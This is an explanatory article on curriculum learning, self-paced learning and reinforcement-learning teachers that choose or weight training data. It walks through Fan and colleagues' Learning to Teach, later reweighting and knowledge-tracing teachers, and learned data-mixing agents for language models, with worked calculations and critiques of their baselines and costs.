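# Reinforcement-learning teachers that schedule training data: how far they can be understood and controlled

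## Curricula, self-paced learning and learned teachers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Training usually goes through the examples in random order, but since the 1980s researchers have also tried deliberate orders. In the past decade, some have used a second model to choose the order. They train this second model by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from trial and reward. The student is the model that people want for some task. The teacher is the model or rule that decides what the student trains on, or how. The schedule is the record of which data the student trained on, in what order and with what weight.

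### How a network trains

Training uses a loss function to measure how wrong the network is on an example. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. A probability of 0.82 gives a loss of 0.2, and 0.08 gives a loss of 2.5.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, using the update new w = old w − η·g, where w stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate. Computing g over all the examples at every step takes a lot of computation, while using a single example gives a very noisy direction. The usual compromise is to compute each step from a mini-batch, a small group of examples. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes the standard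 routine, which is to shuffle the data, split it into mini-batches, take one step per batch, and reshuffle after each full pass (an epoch). Random order is therefore the default baseline for judging other schedules.

A network can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones. Practitioners therefore hold out part of the data, monitor performance on it during training, and often stop once performance stops improving. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes this precaution as ordinary practice.

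*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) includes a short calculation that explains why order matters even if the student eventually trains on all the data. To a first approximation, one gradient step on batch j changes the loss on another batch i by −η(gᵢ·gⱼ), where η is the learning rate and gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients on the two batches. Training on j therefore lowers the loss on i when the gradients point in similar directions and raises it when they conflict. Both gradients depend on the current parameters, so the same batch can be useful at one point in training and useless or harmful at another.

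Before any of this starts, a person has normally fixed three things. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach*, write ordinary training as a function of them:

ω* = the ω in Ω that minimises Σ L(y, f_ω(x)), summed over the examples (x, y) in D

Here D is the training data, L is the loss function, and Ω defines the hypothesis space, the set of functions the student could become. L is usually a smoother substitute for the measure people care about. Accuracy, for example, changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Designers choose Ω before L, and a designer who picks straight lines has ruled out curves, whatever the data. A teacher can in principle supply any of the three, though most research concerns D.

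### Curriculum learning

In an early case from control engineering, Selfridge and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, starting with long, light poles and moving on to shorter, heavier ones, as Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020) recount in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named and formally defined the general idea in *Curriculum Learning*.

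Let P be the distribution of data that the student should eventually learn from. At each stage s, from 0 to 1, every example z has a weight Wₛ(z) between 0 and 1, and the student draws examples in proportion to Wₛ(z)·P(z). The sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls, the entropy of the draws (how widely they spread) keeps rising, and every weight is 1 at the end. The student therefore starts with a narrow part of the data and moves in stages to the full distribution. The definition doesn't specify which part comes first, so whoever builds the curriculum decides whether to start with easy examples and what counts as easy.

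Wang and colleagues split a curriculum into a difficulty measure and a pacing rule. The difficulty measure ranks the examples from easiest to hardest. For text it might use sentence length or word rarity, and for images the number of objects or the time a human annotator needs to answer a question such as whether the image contains an elephant. The pacing rule sets how far up the ranking the student may go at each point in training. One of their examples starts with the easiest 40 per cent of each class and adds 5 percentage points per epoch, so the full set is in use after twelve epochs. Some pacing rules keep the easy data as they add harder data, while others drop each level when they move to the next, which risks the student forgetting it.

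In the 2009 paper, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to tell apart rectangles, ellipses and triangles in small grey images. An easier set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. They trained on the easier set up to a chosen "switch epoch" and on the full variety afterwards, with 20 random starts for each setting. They tried switches from epoch 0, meaning no curriculum, up to epoch 128 of a possible 256. The latest switch gave the lowest test error. Because the networks trained with a curriculum had seen more images in total, the researchers also trained a network on both sets mixed together from the start. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum and about as well as a switch at epoch 16, so extra data probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

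Their language experiment is closer to present uses, and the effect was smaller. The student scored candidate words for the last position in 631 million five-word windows of Wikipedia text. On the first pass it trained only on windows made up of the 5,000 most frequent words, and each later pass added the next 5,000 words, up to 20,000. On test text, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it (lower is better). The difference was small but statistically significant.

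Bengio and colleagues offered two hypotheses for why a curriculum helps. The student may waste less time on noisy or difficult examples that it cannot yet use. Or the curriculum may work as a continuation method, which first solves a smoothed version of a problem and then follows the solution as the smoothing is gradually removed. They acknowledged that the pace in their own experiments was "fixed arbitrarily".

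Curriculum design is still arbitrary. Wang and colleagues know of no way to choose a difficulty measure and a pacing rule for a new task except exhaustive trial, and on whether curricula help at all, they conclude "yes, but not always". Most curricula for language models still rest on heuristics, according to *D³* (2026), a paper on scheduling data for such models. A designed curriculum also doesn't adapt to the student, because once a person has ranked the examples, the ranking stays fixed even if the "hard" ones turn out to be trivial for the student.

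### Self-paced learning

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, proposed ranking examples by the student's current loss instead of by human judgement. They objected to the 2009 experiments because real data rarely comes sorted into easy and hard examples, as the squares and general rectangles did, and because what is easy for a person may not be easy for the algorithm.

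Give each example i a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, write Lᵢ for its current loss, and choose the student's parameters and the weights together so as to minimise

Σ vᵢLᵢ − λ Σ vᵢ

The first sum is the ordinary training loss over the examples in use. Alone, it would be smallest with every weight at zero and no training at all. The second sum prevents this by paying a bonus of λ for each example admitted. (Kumar and colleagues wrote 1/K where later authors write λ, and their full objective has a further term that restrains the parameters. That term does not affect the choice of weights.)

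When the student is held fixed, the losses are constants and the objective becomes Σ vᵢ(Lᵢ − λ). Each term contains only its own example's weight, so the best weight for each example can be found separately. If Lᵢ is below λ, the bracket is negative and the term is lowest at vᵢ = 1, so the example is kept; if Lᵢ is above λ, the bracket is positive and the term is lowest at vᵢ = 0, so the example is left out. Fractional weights are allowed, but none gives a lower value than the better of 0 and 1.

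Take three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5.

| Loss | Lᵢ − λ at λ = 1 | Decision | Lᵢ − λ at λ = 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | keep | −2.8 | keep |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | keep | −2.1 | keep |
| 2.5 | +1.5 | leave out | −0.5 | keep |

At λ = 1, the objective is −0.9 with the first two examples included, and adding the third would raise it to 0.6. At λ = 3, all three examples are included and the objective is −5.4.

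Each round of the full method chooses the example weights with the student fixed, trains the student on the examples it kept, recomputes the losses, and raises the threshold λ for the next round. Kumar and colleagues started with a threshold that included more than half the data and multiplied it by 1.3 each round. The losses also change between rounds, which the table does not show. If training on the first two examples lowered the third example's loss to 0.95, the third would be included at λ = 1 without any change in the threshold.

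The rule's effect on the student is unusually clear. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) proved in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* that, for a given λ, the alternation amounts to minimising Σ min(Lᵢ, λ), the ordinary loss with each example's contribution capped at λ. In the example above, with a cap of 1, the three losses add up to 0.2 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.1, which differs from −0.9 by exactly 3λ, a constant that has no effect on training. An example whose loss is above the cap has zero gradient, so it has no influence on the parameters. This is why the method copes well with wrongly labelled data, but it is also a limitation, because a correct but unusual example with a high loss is ignored too.

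Self-paced learning automatically ranks examples by the student's loss, but a person still chooses the starting value of λ and how fast it grows.

### When the rule is itself learned

Reinforcement learning makes it possible to hand over the other half too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent interacts with an environment step by step. The state is the information it acts on, an action is one of its options, and the policy is the rule that maps states to actions. After an action the agent may receive a reward, and training aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

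The teacher's environment is the student as it trains. The state might include the student's recent losses, the number of steps so far and features of the available data. An action might keep or drop a single example, as in Fan and colleagues' system, or set the domain mixture, the shares of training data drawn from each subject or source. The reward usually measures the student's speed or accuracy on a held-out set. Another common reward is learning progress, the change in the student's performance on a task over a stretch of training. The simplest such teachers treat scheduling as a bandit problem, in which the teacher repeatedly picks a task or data source and observes the reward for that choice only.

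Self-paced learning fits part of this description. Its state is an example's loss and the current λ, its actions are keeping the example or leaving it out, and its policy is a one-line rule. It has no reward because nobody trains the policy. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (Weber, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes self-paced curricula, which adapt to the student but have no parameters of their own, from learned teachers, which have parameters to fit.

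The designer of a reinforcement-learning teacher writes the reward, chooses what goes into the state and lists the permitted actions, but training produces the scheduling rule itself, as a set of network weights. That rule need not put easy material first, and Wang and colleagues note that in several studies the search for a good curriculum ended with one that ran from hard to easy. The teacher typically has to accompany many student training runs before it learns a good policy, and Weber and colleagues judge that this often takes too much computation when the student is large.

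Delayed benefits are also hard to reward. Many reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. At that rate, a benefit that appears a thousand steps later counts for about 0.00004 of its value, so the teacher would learn to favor immediate gains. A designer can instead give a single undiscounted reward at the end of the student's run. The long-term result then counts in full, but the teacher gets no indication of which of its thousands of choices helped.

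### Four questions about a schedule

A designer who writes a one-line rule for the teacher knows what it does, but a trained policy has to be studied. Studying it involves four separate questions: whether people can describe the schedule well enough for someone else to roughly reproduce it, explain its effect on the student, predict that effect before the student trains, and steer the teacher so that the student ends up with the intended properties. Explaining the effect means identifying which feature of the schedule produced the student's result, usually with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see whether the result depends on it.

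Success on one task does not necessarily carry over to another, even when the schedule is not learned. Ding and Ye fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on Sudoku puzzles, mathematical reasoning problems (iGSM) and programming tasks (KodCode), each sorted into four or five levels of difficulty. Training from easy to hard was more accurate than random order on Sudoku (0.205 against 0.164) but less accurate on KodCode (0.580 against 0.607). On iGSM the two were nearly equal, and a schedule that replaced half of each stage with random examples beat both.

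The description is complete here, but it is the same for all three tasks, so it cannot explain why the results differ. Ding and Ye explain the difference by the gradients. On Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles keeps lowering the loss on the easier ones, so the student can move up a level without getting worse at the previous one. This transfer is much weaker on the other two tasks. The explanation is plausible, though three tasks are not many. But it depends on gradients measured in the student during the final stage of the curriculum, which are not available to someone trying to forecast the results from only the data and the planned schedule. A forecast would also not be enough for control, because knowing beforehand that easy-to-hard order would lower accuracy on KodCode is a reason to avoid that order but does not show what to use instead. To reach 0.619 on that task, Ding and Ye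 had to build a new sampler that resets the share of each level according to the measured transfer, and it measures only transfer in loss between the levels of that same task.

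## A teacher that keeps or drops training examples

Ding and Ye wrote their sampler's formula by hand. In *Learning to Teach* (ICLR 2018), Fan and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to make the choices. Later researchers have built on this system and used it as a baseline, and it is small enough to follow from its inputs to its weight updates.

Fan and colleagues state the teacher's problem in general terms. Write μ(D, L, Ω) for the student that ordinary training produces from the data D, the loss function L and the hypothesis space Ω. The teacher's task is to find

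the D, L and Ω that minimize M(μ(D, L, Ω), D_test)

where M measures the student's errors and D_test is the test data. The experiments cover only the choice of D. A footnote describes the other two as easy to try, the conclusion leaves them for future work, and a follow-up paper took up loss functions the same year.

The teacher also has less choice over the data than the formula suggests. To find the best next mini-batch among all the remaining data, it would need the student's predictions on all of it at every step, which takes too much computation. Mini-batches therefore arrive in random order, and the teacher only decides whether to keep or drop each example. It cannot reorder the data or weight some examples more than others. The student takes a gradient step only when the kept examples fill a whole mini-batch. Every step therefore uses the same number of examples whatever the drop rate,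 so smaller or more frequent updates cannot explain why a student learns faster.

### The inputs and the network

Two of the three tasks involve classifying images into ten classes. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small color photographs of things such as cats and dogs. In both tasks, the teacher receives 25 numbers per example.

| Group | What the numbers are | Count |
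|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 for the example's class, 0 for each of the others | 10 |
| Student | Mini-batches so far, average training loss so far, best held-out loss so far | 3 |
| Combined | The student's probability for each class, the rank of the example's loss in its mini-batch, the rank of its margin | 12 |

The margin is the probability of the right class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. If the student gives 0.6 to the right class and 0.3 to the most likely wrong class, the margin is 0.3. The margin is negative when the student's top answer is wrong. Fan and colleagues used ranks for the loss and margin because the raw values made training less stable. A high rank means that an example is hard compared with the others in its batch, which may all be easy.

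None of the 25 numbers describes the image itself, so the teacher cannot distinguish two very different images of a 7 if the student's predictions and the ranks are the same for both.

The third task is to classify film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. The teacher needs only 10 inputs for this task: two for the label, one for the length of the review, three for the student and four for the review and student combined.

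The teacher is a network with d inputs, 12 hidden units and one output. With d = 25, its parameters are

25 × 12 weights + 12 biases + 12 weights + 1 bias = 325

By the same count, the student on MNIST, with 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and 10 outputs, has 397,510.

The teacher keeps each example with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a sigmoid function of its output z. Fan and colleagues started all the weights near zero. They set the last bias to 2 so that the teacher would not discard too much data early on. An untrained teacher therefore has z close to 2 and p close to 0.88 for every example, so it drops about one example in eight at random.

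### One reward for thousands of decisions

An episode is one student's training run. The teacher receives no reward during the run and a single reward at the end:

r = −log(t/T')

Here t is the number of the first mini-batch at which the student's accuracy on a held-out set passes a chosen threshold, and T' is a fixed limit on the number of mini-batches. With natural logarithms, the teacher's reward is −log(1) = 0 if the student reaches the threshold exactly at the limit, −log(1/2) = 0.69 at half the limit, and −log(1/4) = 1.39 at a quarter of the limit. Each halving of t adds 0.69, so going from 8,000 mini-batches to 4,000 raises the reward as much as going from 2,000 to 1,000. The reward does not depend on how good the student eventually becomes or on which mistakes it still makes at the threshold.

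Fan and colleagues trained the teacher with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992. After each episode, the update is in essence

θ ← θ + α (r − b) Σ ∇ log φ(a | s)

where θ stands for the teacher's parameters, α is a step size and φ(a | s) is the probability that the teacher gave to the action a it took in state s. The sum covers every decision in the episode. The baseline b is a moving average of the rewards from earlier episodes. Each term ∇ log φ(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that decision more probable next time. If the episode went better than average, the update makes all its decisions more probable, and if it went worse, less probable.

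Suppose recent students reached the threshold at half the limit, so b = 0.69, and the latest one reached it at a quarter. Then r − b = 0.69. For an example that the teacher kept with p = 0.88, the slope of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.12, so the update raises z in proportion to 0.69 × 0.12 = 0.08. For an example that it dropped despite p = 0.88, the slope is −p = −0.88, so the update lowers z in proportion to 0.69 × 0.88 = 0.61. The second change is larger only because the drop was the less probable choice. Every decision in the episode gets the same credit, 0.69. If the teacher dropped one redundant image and one that the student badly needed, the update makes both kinds of drop more probable.

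The reward has to be credited to many decisions. The teacher was trained on half of the MNIST training set, with 5 per cent of that half held out, which left 28,500 images. At 20 images per mini-batch, one pass over them takes 1,425 mini-batches and 28,500 keep-or-drop decisions, and the reward may come only after several passes. The teacher can improve only because useful kinds of decision occur slightly more often in fast episodes than in slow ones, a difference that emerges over many episodes. The small network probably helps, because with only 325 parameters, an update can shift broad tendencies, such as dropping examples with low loss late in training, but can hardly memorize individual cases. On MNIST, the reward had risen well above its starting level after about 50 episodes, and the teacher's weights changed little after that.

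### An earlier attempt to share out the credit

The same group had earlier tried a more direct way to credit individual decisions. *Neural Data Filter for Bootstrapping Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2017) describes a teacher with the same keep-or-drop action and nearly the same inputs. For IMDB, the teacher was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of nine inputs, adds a bias and applies the sigmoid. The policy therefore has ten parameters, all listed in the paper. The largest weight, 1.10, is on the margin.

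One version of this filter was trained with REINFORCE and another with an actor-critic method, in which a second model, the critic, estimates the value of each action. This lets the teacher update at every step instead of waiting for the end of the run. The reward was the student's held-out accuracy at each step, with later rewards discounted by 0.95 per step. In principle, this setup gives the teacher more feedback with less noise.

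The actor-critic version worked less well than REINFORCE. On IMDB, the student reached 80 per cent accuracy after about 40,000 training examples with the REINFORCE version, against about 80,000 without a filter. The actor-critic version was slower than REINFORCE. For the second test, the researchers damaged a copy of MNIST by inverting between 0 and 90 per cent of the pixels in each image. There the actor-critic version did about as well as no filter. Fan and colleagues suspected that their critic was too simple. The reward may also have been part of the problem. Late in training, accuracy is high whatever the teacher has just done, so a reward based on the level of accuracy mixes the effect of each decision with the effects of thousands of earlier ones. The 2018 system used REINFORCE alone.

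### What the 2018 experiments found

The students were a plain network with one hidden layer for MNIST, a 32-layer convolutional network (ResNet32) for CIFAR-10, and an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes text word by word) for IMDB. For each task, Fan and colleagues split the training data in half and trained the teacher on the first half. They then froze the teacher and used it to teach a fresh student on the second half, whose examples the teacher had never filtered.

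They compared the teacher with three baselines:

- NoTeach is ordinary training on all the data in random order.
- The self-paced baseline drops the K examples with the highest loss in each mini-batch, and K falls steadily from all but one to zero. On MNIST it starts by keeping only the easiest image of each 20.
- RandTeach copies the share of examples that the trained teacher dropped in each epoch, but picks the dropped examples at random.

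In all three tasks the student learned fastest with the trained teacher, measured by the number of examples it trained on. On MNIST it reached 96 per cent accuracy with about 45 per cent of the examples that NoTeach needed. The corresponding shares were about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 75 per cent on IMDB, averaged over five runs. The IMDB saving is about half that of the 2017 filter, but the two results are not strictly comparable because the student's optimizer and the amount of training data also changed.

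The comparison with RandTeach tests whether it matters which examples the teacher drops, and evidently it does. But RandTeach is an easy baseline to beat, because a random subset of randomly ordered data is still randomly ordered. It should therefore do about as well as NoTeach when only the kept examples are counted. The self-paced baseline is more demanding, but it always favors easy examples early on, whereas the teacher came to drop mostly easy ones on the two image tasks. No baseline dropped easy examples by a fixed rule, so the experiments don't show whether a simple hand-written rule would have worked as well.

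In a separate experiment on IMDB, Fan and colleagues aimed for final accuracy, so they changed the reward to the student's held-out accuracy after 15 epochs. They trained the teacher on half of the training data, then used it to teach a student on all of the data until the student stopped improving.

| Teaching | Test accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| None | 88.54% |
| Self-paced | 88.80% |
| Trained teacher | 89.46% |

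The gap between the trained teacher and self-paced learning is statistically significant (p < 0.001). On the 25,000 test reviews, the model trained with the teacher gave about 230 more correct answers than the one trained ordinarily, or 8 per cent fewer errors. The comparison leaves out RandTeach, so dropping some of the data at random might also have raised final accuracy, for example by reducing overfitting.

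### Moving a teacher to another student

A frozen teacher can work with any student that supplies the same inputs. Fan and colleagues trained one with ResNet32 on half of CIFAR-10 and used it on the other half to teach ResNet110, a network with more than three times as many layers. They also trained a teacher with the small MNIST network and used it to teach ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, and tried the reverse. The student learned faster in all three cases. With the MNIST teacher, ResNet32 needed roughly half the CIFAR-10 training data to reach what Fan and colleagues call satisfactory performance.

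This is possible because inputs such as loss rank and margin mean much the same for a photograph as for a digit, and for a deep network as for a shallow one. The label inputs are an exception. The input that marks the digit 3 in MNIST marks cats in CIFAR-10, so anything the teacher has learned about that class is irrelevant after the move. Fan and colleagues found that a teacher without the label inputs did only slightly worse, which fits with the successful transfer.

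A teacher can transfer only between tasks that give it the same number of inputs. Both image tasks have ten classes, which gives the teacher 25 inputs. The IMDB teacher has 10 inputs, so it cannot run on either image task, and a task with 100 classes would need 205. The experiments show that the teacher transfers between image-classification tasks of the same form, but they do not show a general teaching skill.

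### What counting examples leaves out

The learning curves plot accuracy against "effective training instances", the examples that the teacher kept and the student trained on. This measure omits the computation needed to train the teacher and to run the student on the examples that the teacher drops. The student has to make a prediction on every arriving example because the teacher's combined inputs, 12 of its 25 inputs for images, come from that prediction.

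A rough calculation shows that scoring examples can use up much or all of the computation saved by training on fewer of them. Computing gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as computing predictions, so if a prediction takes 1 unit of computation, training on an example takes about 3. Ordinary training on 100 examples then takes 300 units. Suppose a student with a teacher needs to train on only 50 examples, and the teacher drops half of what arrives. Scoring 100 examples takes 100 units and training on the 50 kept takes 150, for a total of 250. The student trains on half the data but saves only 17 per cent of the computation. If the teacher drops two examples in three, scoring takes 150 units and the saving disappears. If the student needs 75 examples, the proportion Fan and colleagues report for IMDB, training takes 225 units and scoring at least 75, which also leaves no saving.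 Reusing the scoring predictions during training would reduce these totals somewhat.

Fan and colleagues measured training time in one test, which used a teacher trained on MNIST to train ResNet32 on CIFAR-10. The student learned faster with the teacher, even counting the time spent computing the teacher's inputs. Scoring examples therefore didn't cancel the teacher's benefit on that task, but it might on IMDB, where the saving in examples was much smaller.

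The measured time did not include training the teacher, which took about 50 episodes on MNIST, each training a new student from scratch. If an episode takes as long as an ordinary run and each later student saves 55 per cent of a run, it takes about 90 students to recover the time spent training the teacher, not counting the time spent on scoring. Transfer can make that number much smaller. The teacher in the timed test had practiced on a small MNIST network, which trains quickly, and then sped up a network that takes much longer to train. The overall time savings from this kind of teacher therefore depend mostly on reusing it.

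### Richer signals from the student

The 2018 teacher receives three summary numbers about the student and its predictions on one example. Two later systems give the teacher more information.

In *Learning to Reweight with Deep Interactions* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2020), the student trains on every example, and the teacher uses the student's internal values to set how much each one counts. For each example, the teacher receives the label and the values of the student's second-to-last layer, and returns the weight σ(W·h + E_y + b). Here σ is the sigmoid, h is the vector of second-to-last-layer values, E_y is a learned number for the class y, and W and b are the remaining parameters. The weights in each mini-batch are then rescaled to add up to 1.

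The weights affect the student's next parameters, which affect the student's performance on the held-out set, so the algorithm can use calculus to compute how a small change in the teacher would have changed that performance. It uses this calculation, rather than reinforcement learning, to update the teacher after every 20 student steps, and traces the effect back through the last two steps.

This addresses the credit problem directly by giving each example its own credit, positive or negative. For a single plain gradient step, Ding and Ye's calculation applies again, so raising the weight of example i changes the held-out loss in proportion to −η(gᵢ·g_val), where gᵢ and g_val are the gradients on that example and on the held-out set. But the performance measure has to be differentiable, whereas REINFORCE can use any numerical measure, including the time it takes to pass a threshold.

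The results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet32 include an informative set of ablations.

| Teacher | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 7.22% |
| The 2018 keep-or-drop teacher | 7.16% |
| New method, surface signals only (training step, average loss, best held-out accuracy, prediction, margin) | 6.54% |
| New method, label only | 6.50% |
| New method, hidden layer only | 6.34% |
| New method, hidden layer and label | 6.20% |

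The 2018 teacher hardly changes the final error. Fan and colleagues explain that it was meant to speed up training. Most of the improvement appears without the hidden layer, which they present as the main advance. A teacher that receives only the label can do little more than set one weight per class and adjust it during training, yet it achieves 0.72 points of the total 1.02-point reduction. The hidden layer adds the other 0.30 points, or 30 of the 10,000 test images. Most of the gain over the 2018 teacher probably comes from the new training method and the graded weights.

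The hidden layer also ties the teacher to one student. When the researchers froze their best teacher and moved it from ResNet32 to ResNet110, the new student had an error of 57.97 per cent, against 6.38 per cent with no teacher. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the error was 92.45 per cent, against 29.57 per cent. They attribute this to the close connection between the teacher and its original student. The same hidden unit can represent unrelated things in different networks, so weights fitted to the first network are of little use in the second. Freezing the teacher may also have contributed, since it had developed alongside its original student and then had to teach an untrained one without adapting.

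Abdelrahman and Wang (2021), in *Learning Data Teaching Strategies Via Knowledge Tracing*, kept reinforcement learning and gave the teacher a memory. Knowledge tracing comes from educational software, where it uses a pupil's past answers to estimate which topics the pupil has mastered. Their version keeps a table with one row for each of N "concepts", which the model learns. They set N to 20 for CIFAR-100, to match the dataset's 20 groups of related classes.

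For each example, the tracing model computes how relevant each concept is, reads the corresponding rows of its memory and predicts the student's loss. Once the actual loss is known, it partly erases those rows and writes in new values. It is trained to make its predictions match the actual losses. The teacher receives a summary of this memory with one row per class and one column per concept, or 2,000 numbers for CIFAR-100. It then sets the share of each class in the next mini-batch, rather than judging examples one by one, and a further set of learned weights favors particular examples within a class.

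The reward is learning progress on the held-out set, measured after each mini-batch, with very small changes counted as zero. Like the less successful version of the 2017 filter, this teacher gets a reward at every step and uses an actor-critic method. But rewarding the change in accuracy does not credit a decision with what the student had already learned.

Abdelrahman and Wang report that students trained with their teacher were 2.8 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the 2018 teacher on all four tasks. On CIFAR-100 with a plain network as the student, accuracy was 62.18 per cent with random sampling, 65.33 with the 2018 teacher and 68.75 with theirs. In their ablation, the new reward on its own added only 0.4 to 0.5 points to the 2018 design. The memory added another 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the learned weights on examples added a further 1.3 to 1.6.

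The new teacher's lead on IMDB may be partly due to a larger training set. It reached 92.24 per cent accuracy, against 88.54 for random sampling, 88.80 for self-paced learning and 89.46 for the 2018 teacher. These three baselines match the 2018 paper's table to the last digit, although the newer paper divided the reviews differently, with 35,000 for training and validation where the 2018 paper had 25,000 for training. Fresh runs seem unlikely to reproduce all three numbers exactly, so the baselines may come from the 2018 paper and its smaller training set. The other three tasks do not have this problem.

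This teacher also worked with a different student from the one it was trained with. On CIFAR-100, a teacher trained with a plain network brought a convolutional network to 74.58 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.82 per cent for the 2018 teacher. Moving the teacher to new data would be harder, because its memory identifies each example by its position in the training set and has no entries for examples from other datasets. Of the three designs, only the 2018 teacher, with its 25 simple inputs, has worked on a different dataset without retraining.

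Researchers have since studied the selection problem in language models. *Actor-Curator* (2026), for instance, keeps the model's reinforcement-learning algorithm and reward fixed and varies only which problems the model trains on at each iteration.

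## Teachers that schedule data for language models

The 2018 teacher evaluated one example at a time and learned from about 50 complete training runs. Neither is practical for a large language model, which may train on billions of words and may occupy many processors for days in a single run. Researchers have instead given the teacher coarser choices, such as the share of each kind of text or the next few hundred problems, and have looked for rewards that do not require training the full student dozens of times.

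Two papers from 2017 treated scheduling as a bandit problem: *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, by Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, and *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, by Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues. Both divided the data into tasks, let the teacher pick the task for each batch, and rewarded it for the student's learning progress. Graves and colleagues measured progress in several ways, including how much the student's loss on a batch fell after training on it. Matiisen and colleagues used the absolute value of the slope of the student's score on a task, so the teacher also earns a reward when the score falls and returns to tasks that the student is forgetting.

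A simple teacher of this kind keeps one estimate Q per task and updates it with Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q, where r is the latest reward and α sets how quickly old rewards lose weight. Suppose a student learning to add stays at 99 per cent accuracy on two-digit sums, rises from 40 to 46 per cent on three-digit sums and stays at 0 on nine-digit sums. The rewards are the changes in accuracy, 0, 0.06 and 0, so the teacher mostly picks three-digit sums until progress there slows. Nobody has to rank the tasks beforehand. But the estimates give no information about tasks the student has not tried, and they are little use for thousands of problems that the student sees only once or twice each.

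### Choosing the mixture of text

Language models learn to predict text during pre-training, and developers often continue this stage on text from one field. The model improves in that field but loses some of its earlier abilities. In *Data Mixing Agent* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model with 3 billion parameters continued training on mathematical text alone. Its score rose from 8.9 to 32.8 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks but fell from 52.8 to 41.4 per cent on eight general ones. Mixing in general text limits this loss, and the paper's teacher sets the mixture.

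A classifier sorted both the general and the mathematical text into 26 topics, such as science, health and pets, which gives 52 domains. At each step, the teacher's action is a list of 52 shares that add up to 1. Its state is the list of all earlier mixtures, each with the student's two scores at that point, one on 500 general-knowledge questions and one on 500 mathematics problems. A score is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to the correct answers. It can show small improvements even when the student still gets most answers wrong.

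The reward is the change in the average of the two scores from one step to the next. If the general score goes from −2.60 to −2.56 and the mathematics score from −1.40 to −1.30, the reward is (0.04 + 0.10)/2 = 0.07. (In practice, Yang and colleagues first rescale the scores to a common range.)

One run of the full student takes about 1,900 GPU hours, so Yang and colleagues could not train the teacher on it. They instead trained 384 small proxy models with 50 million parameters each, each on a different schedule of up to 80 steps. To build a schedule, they drew 20,000 random mixtures at each step and ranked them by a hand-written formula. The formula ranks mixtures higher if they stay close to the previous one, move toward the target field and differ from earlier schedules. For a quarter of the schedules, they always used the top-ranked mixture. For the rest, they picked at random from the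 top 100, 1,000 or 10,000, so that the collection would include poor schedules as well as good ones.

The teacher is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only 2.1 million parameters. It first learned to imitate the 96 schedules made of top-ranked mixtures. It then learned from all 384 by Conservative Q-Learning, a method for learning from a fixed record of past decisions. A critic network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after choosing mixture a in state s. Training pushes Q(s, a) toward

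r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best mixture at the next one. The maximum causes trouble, because the record has no evidence about most possible mixtures. Some of their estimates will be too high by chance, and the maximum picks out exactly those. Conservative Q-Learning therefore adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

α · (average Q of random mixtures − average Q of recorded mixtures)

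This lowers the estimates for mixtures that no proxy was trained on. The teacher learns to output mixtures that the critic scores highly. Both stages together take less than ten minutes because no student has to be trained.

Yang and colleagues compared the teacher with two other methods. RegMix also trains small proxies, but uses them to predict a good mixture, which stays fixed during training. Dynamic Batch Loading changes the shares during training, using a formula based on how far the student's loss on each source exceeds a target. The table gives average benchmark scores for LLaMA-DCLM, a student whose general text came from the same collection (DCLM) as the proxies' text. For this student, the methods set only the shares of general and mathematical text.

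| Method | General (8) | Mathematics (4) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.80 | 8.85 | 38.15 |
| Mathematical text only | 41.37 | 32.80 | 38.51 |
| Dynamic Batch Loading | 50.65 | 29.20 | 43.50 |
| RegMix | 51.36 | 29.31 | 44.01 |
| Teacher, imitation only | 51.86 | 31.14 | 44.95 |
| Teacher with reinforcement learning | 54.04 | 33.02 | 47.03 |

The teacher that only imitates copies the schedules that the hand-written formula ranked highest, regardless of the proxies' scores, so comparing it with the full teacher measures how much learning from those scores helps. The gain was 2.08 points with the original student, and 0.25 and 1.68 points with two other students whose general text came from different collections. The full teacher beat RegMix by about 1.7 points with both of these other students, but with the one that gained 0.25 points, the imitating teacher already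 had most of that lead. Controlling all 52 shares instead of two added almost nothing. The three students averaged 46.84, 45.55 and 45.90 with 52 shares, and 47.03, 45.48 and 45.80 with two.

The same teacher, without retraining, also set the data mixture for a student learning to program. The student averaged 46.30 over ten benchmarks, against 44.85 with RegMix. Its general score fell from 52.8 to 50.9, whereas it had risen slightly in the mathematics run. Yang and colleagues warn that the teacher may do worse in fields further from its training, such as medicine.

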